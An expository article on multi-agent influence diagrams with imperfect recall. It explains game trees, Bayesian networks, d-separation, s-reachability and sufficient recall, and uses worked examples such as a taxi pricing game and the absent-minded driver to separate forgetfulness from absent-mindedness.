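# Multi-agent influence diagrams with imperfect recall: representing forgetfulness, absent-mindedness and mixed policies

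## Background: games drawn as trees and as influence diagrams

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph that represents a game. Its nodes stand for chance events, the players' decisions and their payoffs. Its arrows show which of these depend on which, and what each player observes before acting. The computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the format in 2001 as an alternative to the game tree, the usual drawing of a game with several moves. Analysts use either drawing to try to work out what rational players would do when each player's payoff depends on the others' choices.

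Most work on MAIDs has assumed that players remember what they saw and did. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) drops that assumption. The arrows in a MAID determine what a player remembers, but most of the older results about memory in games concern trees, so studying imperfect recall in MAIDs requires both representations.

### Game trees and information sets

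An extensive-form game is a game drawn as a tree. Play begins at the root. Each branching node belongs either to chance or to one player, each branch is a chance outcome or a player's action, and each leaf lists what every player receives if play ends there.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give a two-move example. A deterrer threatens to retaliate if attacked, and either means the threat or is bluffing. An adversary then attacks or holds back. In the payoffs they list for a simultaneous version of the game, both sides lose 1,000 if the adversary attacks a deterrer who means the threat. If the adversary attacks a bluffer, the adversary gains 1 and the deterrer loses 1. If the adversary holds back, a deterrer who means the threat gains 1 and the adversary loses 1, while a bluffer and its adversary both get 0.

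The tree has one node for the deterrer and two for the adversary, one after each action the deterrer might take. The adversary cannot tell whether the threat is real, so it does not know which of its nodes it has reached. An information set groups nodes that a player cannot tell apart, and every node in the set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could use the available actions to distinguish them. The adversary's two nodes form one information set, so it makes one choice that applies to both. It therefore has two deterministic plans, attack or hold back.

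If the adversary can see whether the deterrer is committed, the moves and payoffs stay the same, but the adversary's single information set splits into two, giving it four plans. One of the new plans is to attack a bluffer and leave a committed deterrer alone, and the deterrer's best reply to that plan is to commit. A player's strategy in a tree assigns a probability distribution over actions to each of the player's information sets, so changing the information sets changes which strategies exist.

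### Bayesian networks

The other ancestor of the MAID comes from probability theory. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph, meaning one whose arrows never lead back to where they started, in which each node is a random variable. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, borrows an example from Judea Pearl. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; either of these can wet the pavement; a wet pavement may be slippery. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable:

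Pr(season) · Pr(rain | season) · Pr(sprinkler | season) · Pr(wet | rain, sprinkler) · Pr(slippery | wet)

With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the other variables, 17 numbers specify the whole distribution, whereas an unstructured table would need 63. The reduction comes entirely from the absent arrows.

Missing arrows also encode independence, which can be checked on the graph with a test called d-separation. Two variables can be dependent only if an open path connects them. Observing a variable in the middle of a chain or a fork closes the path. For example, once you know the pavement is wet, knowing the season doesn't help you predict whether it is slippery. If two arrows on the path point to the same variable, the path is closed unless that variable or something downstream of it is observed, so if you know the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more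 likely.

### The multi-agent influence diagram

A MAID is a Bayesian network with some of its tables left blank for the players to fill in. In Koller and Milch's definition, it consists of a set of agents 1 to n, a directed acyclic graph, and a set of parameters. The nodes of the graph fall into three groups:

- **Chance variables**, drawn as circles, are moves by nature.
- **Decision variables**, drawn as squares, each belong to one agent.
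- **Utility variables**, drawn as diamonds, also belong to one agent each. The value of a utility variable is a number that its parents determine without any randomness.

The parameters supply a conditional distribution for every chance and utility variable. They supply none for the decisions.

The edges come in two kinds. A solid edge leads into a chance or utility variable and represents probabilistic dependence, as in a Bayesian network. A dotted edge leads into a decision and means that the agent observes the variable at its tail before choosing. The values of a decision's parents make up its decision context, which is all the information the agent has when choosing.

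Fox and colleagues' running example involves an autonomous taxi and a passenger, Alice. A chance variable Q records whether the taxi's journey count exceeds a quota. The taxi observes Q and decides whether to offer Alice a discount (T). Alice observes the price and accepts or rejects the ride (A). The taxi seeks profit, but it pays a penalty if Alice rejects the ride while its journey count is below the quota. The municipality uses this penalty to discourage surplus taxis. Alice cares only about the price and her own decision.

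The influence diagram needs only five nodes: Q, T, A and one utility variable for each agent. Dotted edges run from Q to T and from T to A. Solid edges run from the quota, the price and Alice's answer to the taxi's utility, and from the price and her answer to Alice's utility. There is no edge from Q to A because Alice does not know the quota.

A tree needs a larger drawing to show the same fact. Chance moves first, the taxi has two nodes, Alice has four, and there are eight leaves. Alice's four nodes form two information sets. One contains the two nodes that follow a discount, and the other contains the two that follow the full price. In each set, the quota has been met at one node and missed at the other. Adding a dotted edge from Q to A in the MAID would correspond to splitting these two sets into four, one for each node.

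### Policies, expected utility and equilibrium

A decision rule for a decision D, written π_D(D | Pa_D), gives a probability distribution over actions for each decision context. The taxi's rule therefore contains two distributions, one for each state of the quota, and Alice's also contains two, one for each price. An agent's policy is the collection of its decision rules, and a policy profile collects the policies of all agents. A rule is pure if it gives every action probability 0 or 1. A policy defined this way is behavioural, because the agent randomises afresh at each decision. An agent can instead use a mixed policy, under which it randomises once before play.

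Once every agent has filled in its rules, no table is blank and the MAID is an ordinary Bayesian network. Its joint distribution multiplies the given probabilities of the chance and utility variables by the chosen probabilities of the decisions. For the taxi game, with lower-case letters for values and u_T and u_A for the two utilities, that is

Pr^π(q, t, a, u_T, u_A) = Pr(q) · π_T(t | q) · π_A(a | t) · Pr(u_T | q, t, a) · Pr(u_A | t, a)

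The expected utility of agent i under a profile π, written EU^i(π), is the expected sum of that agent's utility variables under this distribution. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

EU^i(π^i, π^−i) ≥ EU^i(σ^i, π^−i) for every agent i and every alternative policy σ^i

where π^−i denotes the policies of everyone except i.

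In this example, with invented numbers, the count is below the quota half the time. A discounted ride is worth 1 to Alice, a full-price ride −1, and no ride 0. The taxi gets 3 from a full-price ride and −1 from a discounted one. A rejection gives it 0 when the count is above the quota and −2 when the count is below.

Suppose the taxi offers a discount only when it is below the quota, and Alice accepts only discounts. The taxi's expected utility is ½ · (−1) + ½ · 0 = −½ and Alice's is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. If the taxi offered the full price below the quota, Alice would refuse and the taxi would get −2 instead of −1. If it offered a discount above the quota, it would get −1 instead of 0. Alice cannot do better by changing her policy either, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

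There is another equilibrium, in which Alice rejects every ride and the taxi never offers a discount. The taxi expects −1, and no other policy would help it because Alice refuses whatever it offers. Alice expects 0, and her policy of rejecting discounts doesn't lower her payoff because she is never offered one. This equilibrium is unreasonable, since Alice would be refusing an offer she likes, but Nash's condition allows it because it does not require an agent to choose well in a decision context that never comes up.

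### Converting one drawing into the other

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, give procedures in both directions. The route from MAID to tree follows Koller and Milch:

1. List the chance and decision variables in an order that puts parents before children.
2. Build a tree that branches on each variable in turn.
3. Label each chance branch with the probability from that variable's table, using the values of its parents along the path so far, and delete branches of probability zero.
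4. Put two nodes for the same decision into one information set exactly when the paths to them agree on the values of that decision's parents.
5. At each leaf, add up each agent's utility variables.

In the taxi game, the order is Q, T, A. The paths "below quota, discount" and "above quota, discount" agree on T, which is Alice's only parent, so step 4 joins their endpoints in one information set. The dotted edges thus determine the information sets. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of variables it branches on. To find equilibria, it only needs to branch on the decisions and the variables that agents observe. A MAID yields several trees if its variables can be ordered in more than one way.

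Converting a tree into a MAID requires knowledge that the tree does not contain. The tree for two successive coin flips, for example, has three chance nodes, two of which represent the second flip, but nothing in the tree marks those two as the same event. The modeller has to group such nodes into what Hammond and colleagues call intervention sets, each of which stands for one real-world variable. The procedure then merges each set into a single node, deletes arrows into a decision from any variable whose value the agent does not know at that point, and splits the leaves into a utility variable for each agent. Without this knowledge, the modeller can make every chance node and every information set its own variable, which gives a correct but unnecessarily large MAID.

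Either way, the two games are equivalent in that each strategy in the tree matches a class of policies in the MAID that differ only in decision contexts that cannot arise or cannot matter, and matching profiles give every agent the same expected utility. Nash equilibria in one game therefore correspond to Nash equilibria in the other. The standard conversion makes one decision node from each information set, but if a player cannot tell whether it has already moved, a single path through the tree may cross the same set twice. Hammond and colleagues handle this by adding a separate chance node for each time the player acts.

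### What each drawing makes easy to see

The MAID's advantage over the tree is clearest with payoffs. No edge joins Q to Alice's utility, so a reader can see at once that she does not care about the quota. In the tree, the reader would have to compare payoffs at the eight leaves and notice that Alice's match in pairs.

Game theorists usually exclude equilibria like the silly one above by requiring play to be an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that one can solve separately. This requirement excludes nothing in the taxi tree, which has no proper subgames because Alice's information sets include both states of the quota. The MAID does have proper subgames, as Fox and colleagues point out. Alice's decision and her utility form one, because she can work out her best answer to a given discount without knowing anything about Q. Under the requirement, she must accept,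 which rules out the equilibrium in which she refuses everything.

A player's ignorance matters more in the job-market game from Fox's thesis. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and chooses whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, seeing the degree but not the temperament. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, but loses 1 by going to university if hard-working and 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. As in the taxi game, no edge runs from the hidden variable to the second mover's decision. But here a solid edge runs from temperament to the firm's utility, so the firm has to infer the worker's temperament, and the inference depends on the worker's policy.

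In one equilibrium, lazy workers skip university and hard workers attend with probability ½. A third of the applicants without a degree are then hard workers. The firm expects a payoff of ⅓ · 3 + ⅔ · (−2) = −⅓ from hiring one of these applicants and ⅓ · (−1) = −⅓ from rejecting them, so it is willing to randomise. It hires them with probability ⅘, which makes hard workers indifferent between going to university and not going. The game also has an equilibrium in which nobody goes to university and another in which everybody does.

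Trees are better for asymmetric games. If one opening move ends the game and another leads to several more rounds, the tree shows this, while a MAID still has a node for every later variable and needs filler values for those that never occur. MAIDs are also awkward when A depends on B in some circumstances and B depends on A in others. Koller and Milch claim that a MAID never takes more space than the equivalent tree. This holds if the modeller stores the probabilities in a branching format, but full tables can contain many entries for combinations that never happen. Fox concedes that the more exotic refinements of Nash equilibrium are better developed for trees.

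### How the framework developed

Decision analysts devised influence diagrams in the mid-1970s for problems with a single decision-maker. The usual assumption was that this person forgets nothing, so all earlier observations were available at each later decision, even if the diagram had no arrows showing this. Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson dropped this assumption in 2001 with limited-memory influence diagrams, in which the decision-maker knows only the variables with arrows into the current decision. Their work is the main single-agent precedent for multi-agent influence diagrams with imperfect recall.

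Koller and Milch published the full account of the multi-agent version in 2003, with a graphical test for which decisions are relevant to which others and a method of solving large games piece by piece. Until 2021, the theory of MAIDs covered little more than Nash equilibria. That year, Hammond and colleagues defined subgames and two stricter kinds of equilibrium for MAIDs and released software to compute equilibria. Also in 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues published work on single-agent causal influence diagrams, whose arrows represent causes, partly to study the incentives of AI systems. Hammond's group combined the two lines of work in a 2023 paper on causal games. These games can be used to work out, for instance, how a worker would fare if forced to attend university, which may depend on whether the firm learns of this in time to adapt. The paper also uses mechanised graphs, which add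 a node for the distribution or decision rule behind each variable.

Later in 2023, Fox and colleagues applied the mechanised graph to memory in what they believe is the first study focused on imperfect recall in influence diagrams with several agents. At each decision in a MAID, an agent remembers only the variables with dotted edges into that decision. If an agent observes something at its first decision, it makes its next decision without that information unless the modeller draws a second dotted edge from the observation to the next decision.

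## Marking what each agent remembers

An agent has perfect recall if the modeller has drawn every one of these extra edges. At each decision, the agent then observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. Fox and colleagues state this as a condition on parents. Some ordering of the agent's decisions must satisfy

Pa_D ∪ {D} ⊆ Pa_D′ whenever D comes before D′

An agent can fail this condition without harm, because what it forgets may be irrelevant to what it does next. A weaker condition, sufficient recall, covers many such cases. Testing for it requires a second graph that shows which decision rules depend on which others.

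### The perfect-recall test

Under perfect recall, each of an agent's decisions has more parents than the one before it, so the modeller doesn't have to try every ordering. The modeller can sort the decisions by number of parents and compare neighbours in the list. If the parents of each decision include the previous decision and all of its parents, the same holds for every earlier decision, and the agent has perfect recall.

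The taxi and Alice pass automatically because each makes only one decision. To give the taxi something to forget, suppose that after Alice answers, the taxi must report to the municipality whether its journey count was below the quota. The report is a new decision, R. The fine is a new utility variable, F, which is 0 for a correct report and −3 for a wrong one. Solid edges run from Q and R to F. Dotted edges run from Q and T to R, because the taxi keeps records of its journey count and its price.

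The pricing decision T has one parent, the journey count Q. For perfect recall, the parents of R must include T and whatever the taxi observed at T, which is Q. R has both as parents, so the taxi has perfect recall. If we erase the edge from Q to R, the taxi remembers the price but forgets the journey count. The only parent of R is then T, so the taxi no longer has perfect recall. Reversing the order of the decisions doesn't help, because R would then have to be a parent of T.

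The test doesn't require the taxi to observe Alice's answer, since perfect recall only means that an agent keeps the information it already had. Perfect information is stricter because it requires a single ordering of all the agents' decisions to satisfy the same condition. The original taxi game lacks perfect information because Alice moves after the taxi and doesn't observe the quota.

### Adding the mechanisms

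Unlike the perfect-recall test, which treats all missing edges alike, the mechanised graph takes payoffs into account. It gives each variable in the MAID one new parent, called its mechanism. For a chance or utility variable V, the mechanism Θ_V is V's probability table or payoff function. For a decision D, the mechanism Π_D has an entire decision rule as its value. The taxi game without the report has five mechanisms: Θ_Q, Π_T, Π_A and a Θ for each of the utilities U_T and U_A.

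At this stage no edges connect the mechanisms, and the graph is called the independent mechanised graph. The modeller then adds an edge from a mechanism to a decision rule wherever the mechanism is relevant to that rule. No edges lead into the Θ nodes because the modeller fixes their values, whereas agents choose their decision rules based on everything else. Fox notes that some earlier papers draw the edges between decision rules in the opposite direction.

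A mechanism matters to Π_D, or is strategically relevant to it, if changing that mechanism alone can make an optimal rule for D no longer optimal. The definition needs a further clause for decision contexts that never arise. If the taxi never offers a discount, "reject everything" is an optimal rule for Alice, but it stops being optimal once the taxi starts offering them. "Accept only discounts" gives the same behaviour at full price and is optimal both before and after the change, so the taxi's rule should not count as relevant to Alice's.

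The clause does this by counting a change only if it also excludes every alternative that agrees with the original rule in the contexts that were possible before the change. Fox and colleagues' printed version refers instead to the contexts that are possible after the change. With that wording the clause would have no effect, because rules that differ only in impossible contexts give the same payoff.

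### What to look for in the graph

Checking the definition directly would mean searching through all possible probabilities and payoffs. Fox's proofs suggest a shortcut. Hold everything fixed except the rule for D, and let U be the sum of the agent's utilities downstream of D, meaning those that can be reached from D by following arrows. The agent wants to maximise

Σ_pa Pr(pa) · Σ_d π_D(d | pa) · E[U | d, pa]

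where pa ranges over the decision contexts and d over the actions. Another mechanism can enter this expression in two places. It can change Pr(pa), the probability of each context, or E[U | d, pa], the payoff the agent expects from an action in that context. If a context has any positive probability, its exact probability doesn't affect which action is best there. The modeller therefore only needs to know whether the mechanism can change the expected payoff once the context and the action are given.

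That is a question about conditional independence, which we can answer with d-separation, the path test for Bayesian networks. A path can follow arrows in either direction. An observed variable W blocks a path at a chain (→ W →) or a fork (← W →). Where two arrows meet (→ W ←), the path is blocked unless W or one of its descendants is observed. The observed variables d-separate X from Z if every path between X and Z is blocked. X and Z are then independent, given those variables, under any probabilities that fit the graph. If a path stays open, X and Z are dependent, given those variables, under at least one choice of probabilities.

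*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) applies this to the job-market game. When nothing is observed, the firm's payoff and the worker's payoff are dependent because temperament and the hiring decision affect both. Observing temperament and the hiring decision blocks every path between the two payoffs, including the path through the worker's education.

Koller and Milch's criterion, s-reachability, applies d-separation to the independent mechanised graph. A mechanism M_V is s-reachable from Π_D if observing D and its parents does not d-separate M_V from the agent's utilities downstream of D. The modeller then draws an edge from M_V to Π_D.

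The criterion is sound, meaning that every strategically relevant mechanism is s-reachable. If an edge is missing, the mechanism therefore doesn't matter, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. The criterion is also complete, meaning that every s-reachable mechanism is relevant for some probabilities, payoffs and policies, though not necessarily those of the game at hand. For example, if the taxi earned the same amount whatever happened, no rule of Alice's could affect its best choice, but the graph would still have the edge.

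### The taxi game's mechanised graph

The original taxi game has two decision rules, so there are two questions to ask.

Alice's rule matters to the taxi's rule if there is an open path from Π_A to U_T when T and its parent Q are observed. The path Π_A → A → U_T is open because A is unobserved, so the graph gets an edge from Π_A to Π_T. This makes sense because the taxi can't tell whether a discount is worthwhile without knowing how Alice responds to prices.

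The other direction depends on whether there is an open path from Π_T to U_A when A and its parent T are observed. Every path begins Π_T → T. Paths that continue forwards from T, either directly to U_A or through A, are blocked at T because it is an observed variable in a chain. A path can also go backwards from T to Q, because two arrows meet at T and T is observed. But from Q it can only continue to U_T, where two arrows meet and nothing is observed, so this path is blocked too. The graph therefore has no edge from Π_T to Π_A, which means that once Alice knows the price, she doesn't need to know why the taxi set it.

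If Alice cared about the quota, the diagram would have an edge from Q to U_A. This edge would open the path Π_T → T ← Q → U_A, and Alice would have to work out what the price revealed about the quota. The job-market game has a similar open path, which runs from the worker's rule to the degree, back to temperament and on to the firm's utility. The worker's best choice also depends on how the firm treats degrees, so each rule is relevant to the other.

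Applying the same test to the Θ nodes adds two edges to the taxi game, one from each agent's payoff function to that agent's rule. Alice's payoff function has no edge to the taxi's rule, because her preferences affect the taxi only through her behaviour, which Π_A already describes. Θ_Q has no edge to either rule, because the taxi sees the quota before it acts and Alice doesn't care about the quota, so neither needs to know how often the count falls below it.

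Mishra and colleagues use a different standard in their mechanised graphs, counting a mechanism as relevant if it can change the set of best responses in any way, including by making some contexts impossible. By that standard, the taxi's rule is relevant to Alice's, because rejecting everything is a best response only if she never gets a discount. This dependence underlies the unreasonable equilibrium in which she refuses every ride. The standard suits the study of all Nash equilibria, but it is not useful for testing memory. Even an agent with perfect recall would usually produce a cycle, since its earlier rules affect which contexts it meets later. The tests below therefore use s-reachability.

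### Sufficient recall and sufficient information

An agent has sufficient recall if the edges among its own decision rules contain no cycle. Fox and colleagues take this condition from Milch and Koller. A game has sufficient information if the edges among all the agents' decision rules contain no cycle. Every agent in such a game has sufficient recall, because removing nodes from a graph can't create a cycle.

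The original taxi game has only one edge between decision rules, from Π_A to Π_T, so it has sufficient information but not perfect information. An analyst can find Alice's best rule first and then the taxi's. The job-market game has sufficient recall because each agent has a single rule, but it lacks sufficient information because the worker's rule and the firm's form a cycle. These conditions help determine which kinds of equilibrium must exist. They assume that each decision has its own rule, so they need more care when an agent can't tell whether it has already acted.

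Both tests run in polynomial time, so their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. Each s-reachability check takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. For ten decisions, the modeller checks 90 ordered pairs of rules and then runs a standard search for cycles. The modeller doesn't need to calculate expected utilities or list the possible policies, whose number can grow exponentially.

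### Why perfect recall is more than enough

Fox proves that perfect recall implies sufficient recall by considering whether Π_D matters to Π_D′, where the same agent makes decision D before decision D′. Under perfect recall, the agent observes both D and the parents of D when it chooses D′.

Any path from Π_D goes first to D. If it continues forwards, it stops at D, which is an observed variable in a chain. If it goes backwards to one of D's parents, it stops at that parent, which is also observed and has an arrow to D. No path is open, so the earlier rule is irrelevant to the later one. All the edges among the agent's rules therefore run from later decisions to earlier ones, so they can't form a cycle.

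An agent with perfect recall has no cycle among its decision rules, but an agent without such a cycle can still have imperfect recall. In Fox's counterexample, an agent observes X and chooses A, then chooses B after observing only A. The agent has forgotten X, but its two decision rules form no cycle.

The table compares variations on the taxi's report to show what makes the reporting rule matter to the pricing rule. The municipality asks about either the quota or the price, and F depends on the report and on the true answer to that question. An arrow from Π_R to Π_T means that the reporting rule matters.

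| Subject of report | Taxi observes at R | Perfect recall? | Edges between the taxi's rules | Sufficient recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Quota and price | Yes | Π_R → Π_T | Yes |
| Quota | Price only | No | Both directions | No |
| Quota | Quota only | No | None | Yes |
| Price | Price only | No | Π_R → Π_T | Yes |
| Quota | Nothing | No | None | Yes |

The graph in the second row, which failed the perfect-recall test because of one missing edge, also fails the weaker test because the path Π_T → T ← Q → F is open. The taxi has to infer the quota from the price it charged, and what it can infer depends on its own pricing rule.

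The payoffs from the earlier example show why this is a problem. In that example, Alice accepts only discounts, and the taxi expects a payoff of −½ if it offers them only below the quota. The taxi can keep that payoff here, without paying any fines, by reporting "below" whenever it remembers offering a discount.

Suppose the taxi does the reverse, offering discounts only above the quota and reporting "above" after a discount. It still never pays a fine, but it loses 2 when Alice rejects a ride below the quota and 1 on a discounted ride above it, so it expects ½ · (−2) + ½ · (−1) = −1½. Changing only the pricing rule makes things worse, because if the taxi offered a discount below the quota, it would gain 1 on the ride but then file a wrong report and lose 3. Changing only the reporting rule also leads to fines. The taxi can reach the better policy only by changing both rules together, so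 an analyst who improves one rule at a time may never find it.

This difficulty disappears when the taxi remembers the quota. Telling the truth is then the best reporting rule regardless of how the taxi sets its prices, so the analyst can work out that rule before the pricing decision.

### Which memories matter

In the last row of the table, the taxi has forgotten both the quota and the price, and it has sufficient recall, which it lacks when it remembers the price. The cycle disappears because the taxi has no price to interpret when it files the report, and so no reason to consult its pricing rule. But the taxi is worse off, because it can only guess and expects to lose 1½ in fines. Sufficient recall only means that an analyst can work through the agent's rules in order, so an agent can have it and still be harmed by forgetting.

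A separate d-separation check shows whether remembering a particular variable could help an agent make a later decision. If that decision and its existing parents d-separate the forgotten variable from the agent's utilities downstream of the decision, the agent's expected payoff from each action is the same whatever the forgotten value was, so remembering it could not improve the choice.

In the third row of the table, the taxi has forgotten the price. The price is useless here because the fine depends only on the quota and the report, both of which are observed. In the fourth row, the taxi has forgotten the quota, which is useless for the same reason when the municipality asks about the price. In the second and fifth rows, the forgotten quota has an edge directly to F, so remembering it would help.

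A modeller can use this check both to justify leaving edges out and to simplify a diagram. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about causality in games*, point out that one can often remove edges that carry ignorable information before solving a game. The edge from the price to the report, in the first row of the table, is one of these. Removing it reduces the contexts that the reporting rule has to cover from four to two, and the number of pure rules from 16 to four, and the taxi can do just as well.

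### Memory in composed models

Benthall and Lujan (2026) use the same ideas to build large decision models from smaller ones. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, they join two single-agent models at a set of shared variables called a bridge. They cite sufficient recall as background and describe it as enough access to the past to make an optimal choice. The example of the taxi that remembers nothing shows that this description is looser than the formal definition. Their own result relies on strategic relevance and d-separation rather than on sufficient recall.

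The result applies to models in which the second part's decisions and their parents d-separate the bridge from the second part's utilities. Then no decision in the second part strategically relies on a decision in the first. An analyst can solve the second part for each value of the bridge, then use the answers to solve the first. If each part has 100 possible policies and the bridge has 10 values, this takes about 100 · 10 + 100 = 1,100 evaluations instead of 100 · 100 = 10,000. The condition does not rule out cycles within either part, so each part could still lack sufficient recall.

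One of Benthall and Lujan's examples is a consumer who lives for two periods and forms habits. Whatever the consumer doesn't spend in the first period becomes wealth in the second. But the more the consumer spent in the first period, the less satisfying any given amount of spending is in the second. If the consumer observed only wealth before the second decision, a path would remain open from first-period spending, through habit, to second-period utility. Benthall and Lujan block it by letting the consumer observe the habit as well. The consumer still lacks perfect recall, because the second decision has no edge from first-period wealth, but that information is no longer needed. The extra edge adds computation, because the analyst must solve the second period for every combination of wealth and habit.

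In all these diagrams, an agent either observes an earlier variable exactly or doesn't observe it at all. Benthall and Lujan represent partial memory by adding a variable for what the agent stores. In one model, a consumer with a hidden source of income can carry a single bit from one period to the next and chooses a rule for setting it. In another, the memory holds a number that picks up random noise between periods. The consumer chooses the scale of the noise, r, and pays 1/r, so a more accurate memory costs more.

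## Telling forgetfulness from absent-mindedness

The perfect-recall test depends only on what an agent observes before each decision. Suppose two agents each make two decisions and observe nothing before either. One knows it is making its second decision but has forgotten its first choice. The other can't tell whether it has already made a decision. Their ordinary graphs look the same because neither has any dotted edges.

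Fox and colleagues call an agent forgetful if it no longer remembers an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier decision, and absent-minded if it doesn't know whether it has already made a decision. In the mechanised graph, the two cases differ in the number of decision-rule nodes.

### One draw for each edge

A decision rule assigns probabilities to actions, so the agent has to draw from it to get an action. Fox and colleagues read each edge from a mechanism to an ordinary variable as one independent draw. If each of two decisions has its own rule node, the agent draws once from each rule. If a single rule node has edges to both decisions, the agent draws twice from the same distribution, and the results can differ.

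Suppose both decisions are between yes and no. An agent with two rules chooses the probability p of yes at the first decision and the probability q of yes at the second. The chance of yes followed by no is p · (1 − q), which the agent can raise to 1 by setting p = 1 and q = 0. An agent with one rule for both decisions chooses only p, so its chance of yes followed by no is p · (1 − p), which is at most ¼.

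An agent has imperfect recall if, in every ordering of its decisions, some decision D_k lacks an edge from an earlier decision D_j or from one of D_j's parents. The agent is forgetful if such a D_j and D_k have distinct rules. It is absent-minded if one of its rule nodes has edges to more than one decision. A modeller checking for forgetfulness should list the decisions in the order of play, because a backwards list would show missing edges even for an agent that remembers everything.

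### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of absent-mindedness comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver on a highway passes two exits. Taking the first gives a payoff of 0, taking the second gives 4, and staying on the highway gives 1. The exits look the same, and at each one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other.

The tree for this game has two decision nodes. At the first junction, exiting ends the game and continuing leads to the second junction. Since the driver can't tell the junctions apart, both nodes belong to one information set, and any path that continues past the first junction enters that set twice. Theorists who work with trees define absent-mindedness by this repeated entry. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020), a player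 is absent-minded if one node lies on the path to another node in the same information set.

The MAID has two decision nodes, D_1 and D_2, with a solid edge from each to the utility U. Neither decision has a parent. The mechanised graph adds one rule node, Π_D, with edges to both D_1 and D_2, and the payoff function Θ_U, with edges to U and Π_D. Since the driver observes nothing, her rule is a single number p, the probability of exiting.

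The tree stops when the driver exits, but in the diagram D_2 has a value even if she left the highway at D_1. The payoff function has to ignore it:

| D_1 | D_2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Exit | 0 |
| Exit | Continue | 0 |
| Continue | Exit | 4 |
| Continue | Continue | 1 |

The correct table gives 4 only if D_1 is "continue" and D_2 is "exit". The driver therefore gets 4 with probability (1 − p) · p, the chance that she continues at one draw and exits at the next. If the table gave 4 whenever D_2 is "exit", a driver who exits at every opportunity would get 4, although she never reaches the second junction.

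An agent can be both absent-minded and forgetful. Suppose the driver stops for dinner at the end of her journey and can't recall which exit she took, if any. Her choice of restaurant has a separate decision rule, because she knows she is no longer at a junction. She was absent-minded at the junctions, and she is forgetful about the exits when she chooses where to eat.

### Two games with the same ordinary graph

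Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two variations on matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin. Alice wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ.

In one variation, Bob submits his move in advance (B_1) and confirms it on game day (B_2). If he confirms a different move from the one he submitted, he forfeits the game. Bob is forgetful, so on game day he doesn't know what he submitted, but he does know that it is game day. He can therefore have one rule for submitting and another for confirming. If both rules are "always heads", his moves match even though he has forgotten the first. He risks a forfeit only when he randomises separately at the two decisions.

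In the other variation, the coins start heads up and Bob decides whether to turn his over. If he turns it, he has nothing left to decide. If he keeps heads, he later sees a coin showing heads and decides again, and turning it this time incurs a penalty. Bob is absent-minded because he sees heads at both decisions and can't remember whether he has already made the first.

The ordinary graph is the same in both games. It contains Alice's decision A, Bob's decisions B_1 and B_2, and a utility for each player. All three decisions have edges to both utilities, and there are no edges between decisions. The missing edge from B_1 to B_2 shows that Bob has imperfect recall, but not which kind.

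The mechanised graph for forgetful Bob has three rule nodes: Π_A, Π_B1 and Π_B2. Each is relevant to the other two, since all three decisions affect both payoffs and nobody observes anything. The mechanised graph for absent-minded Bob has two rule nodes, Π_A and Π_B, and Π_B has edges to both B_1 and B_2. If we ignore the payoffs, the joint distributions over the decisions differ only in Bob's part:

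- **Forgetful Bob:** π_A(a) · π_B1(b_1) · π_B2(b_2)
- **Absent-minded Bob:** π_A(a) · π_B(b_1) · π_B(b_2)

As with the driver, absent-minded Bob's second decision matters only after some of his first choices. If he turns the coin at B_1, the payoff must not depend on B_2. Fox and colleagues seem to overlook this in their proof about the game. They treat "turn, then keep" as a forfeit, although in their game tree Bob makes no second decision after turning the coin. Their conclusion that the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies still holds after this correction.

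### What it takes to share a rule

Two decisions D_i and D_j can share a rule only if they have the same actions and the same possible observations:

dom(D_i) = dom(D_j) and dom(Pa_Di) = dom(Pa_Dj)

where dom stands for the set of possible values. A rule is a table with a row for each decision context and a column for each action, so one table can serve two decisions only if its rows and columns fit both. The parents don't have to be the same variables. Someone who reads a thermometer every morning and evening before choosing a coat observes two different temperatures, but the possible readings are the same, so one rule will do.

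Perfect recall makes sharing impossible. If D_j comes before D_k, an agent with perfect recall observes at D_k everything it observed at D_j, plus its choice at D_j. Every variable has at least two values, so D_k has at least twice as many contexts as D_j, and the same table cannot fit both. The taxi with perfect recall has two contexts when it sets its price and four when it files its report. If the driver could remember her choice at the first junction, D_2 would have two contexts and D_1 only one.

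Decisions can meet both conditions and still need separate rules. Forgetful Bob's decisions meet them, because he chooses between heads and tails each time and observes nothing either time. He still has two rules, because he knows whether he is submitting or confirming. The ordinary graph doesn't record this knowledge, so the modeller has to take it from the story and represent it by drawing two rule nodes. The taxi that observes only the quota at both of its decisions has matching possible observations, but it chooses a price at one decision and a report at the other, so the two decisions cannot share a rule.

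A shared rule also makes the test for sufficient recall unreliable, because the test assumes that each decision has its own rule. Bob has only one rule node, which can't form a cycle by itself, so he passes the test even though he is absent-minded. The modeller should therefore check for shared rules first, and rely on the test only if there are none.

### Other encodings

Hammond and colleagues represented absent-mindedness two years earlier without shared rules. In their version of the driver's game, one decision node D stands for the driver's strategy, and two chance nodes, X_1 and X_2, stand for what she does at each junction. Edges run from D to both chance nodes, and the payoff depends on D only through them. Another edge runs from X_1 to X_2, because a path in the tree passes through one junction and then the other. This edge lets the modeller give X_2 a null value whenever X_1 is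 an exit, so the diagram doesn't have to include a choice that the driver never makes.

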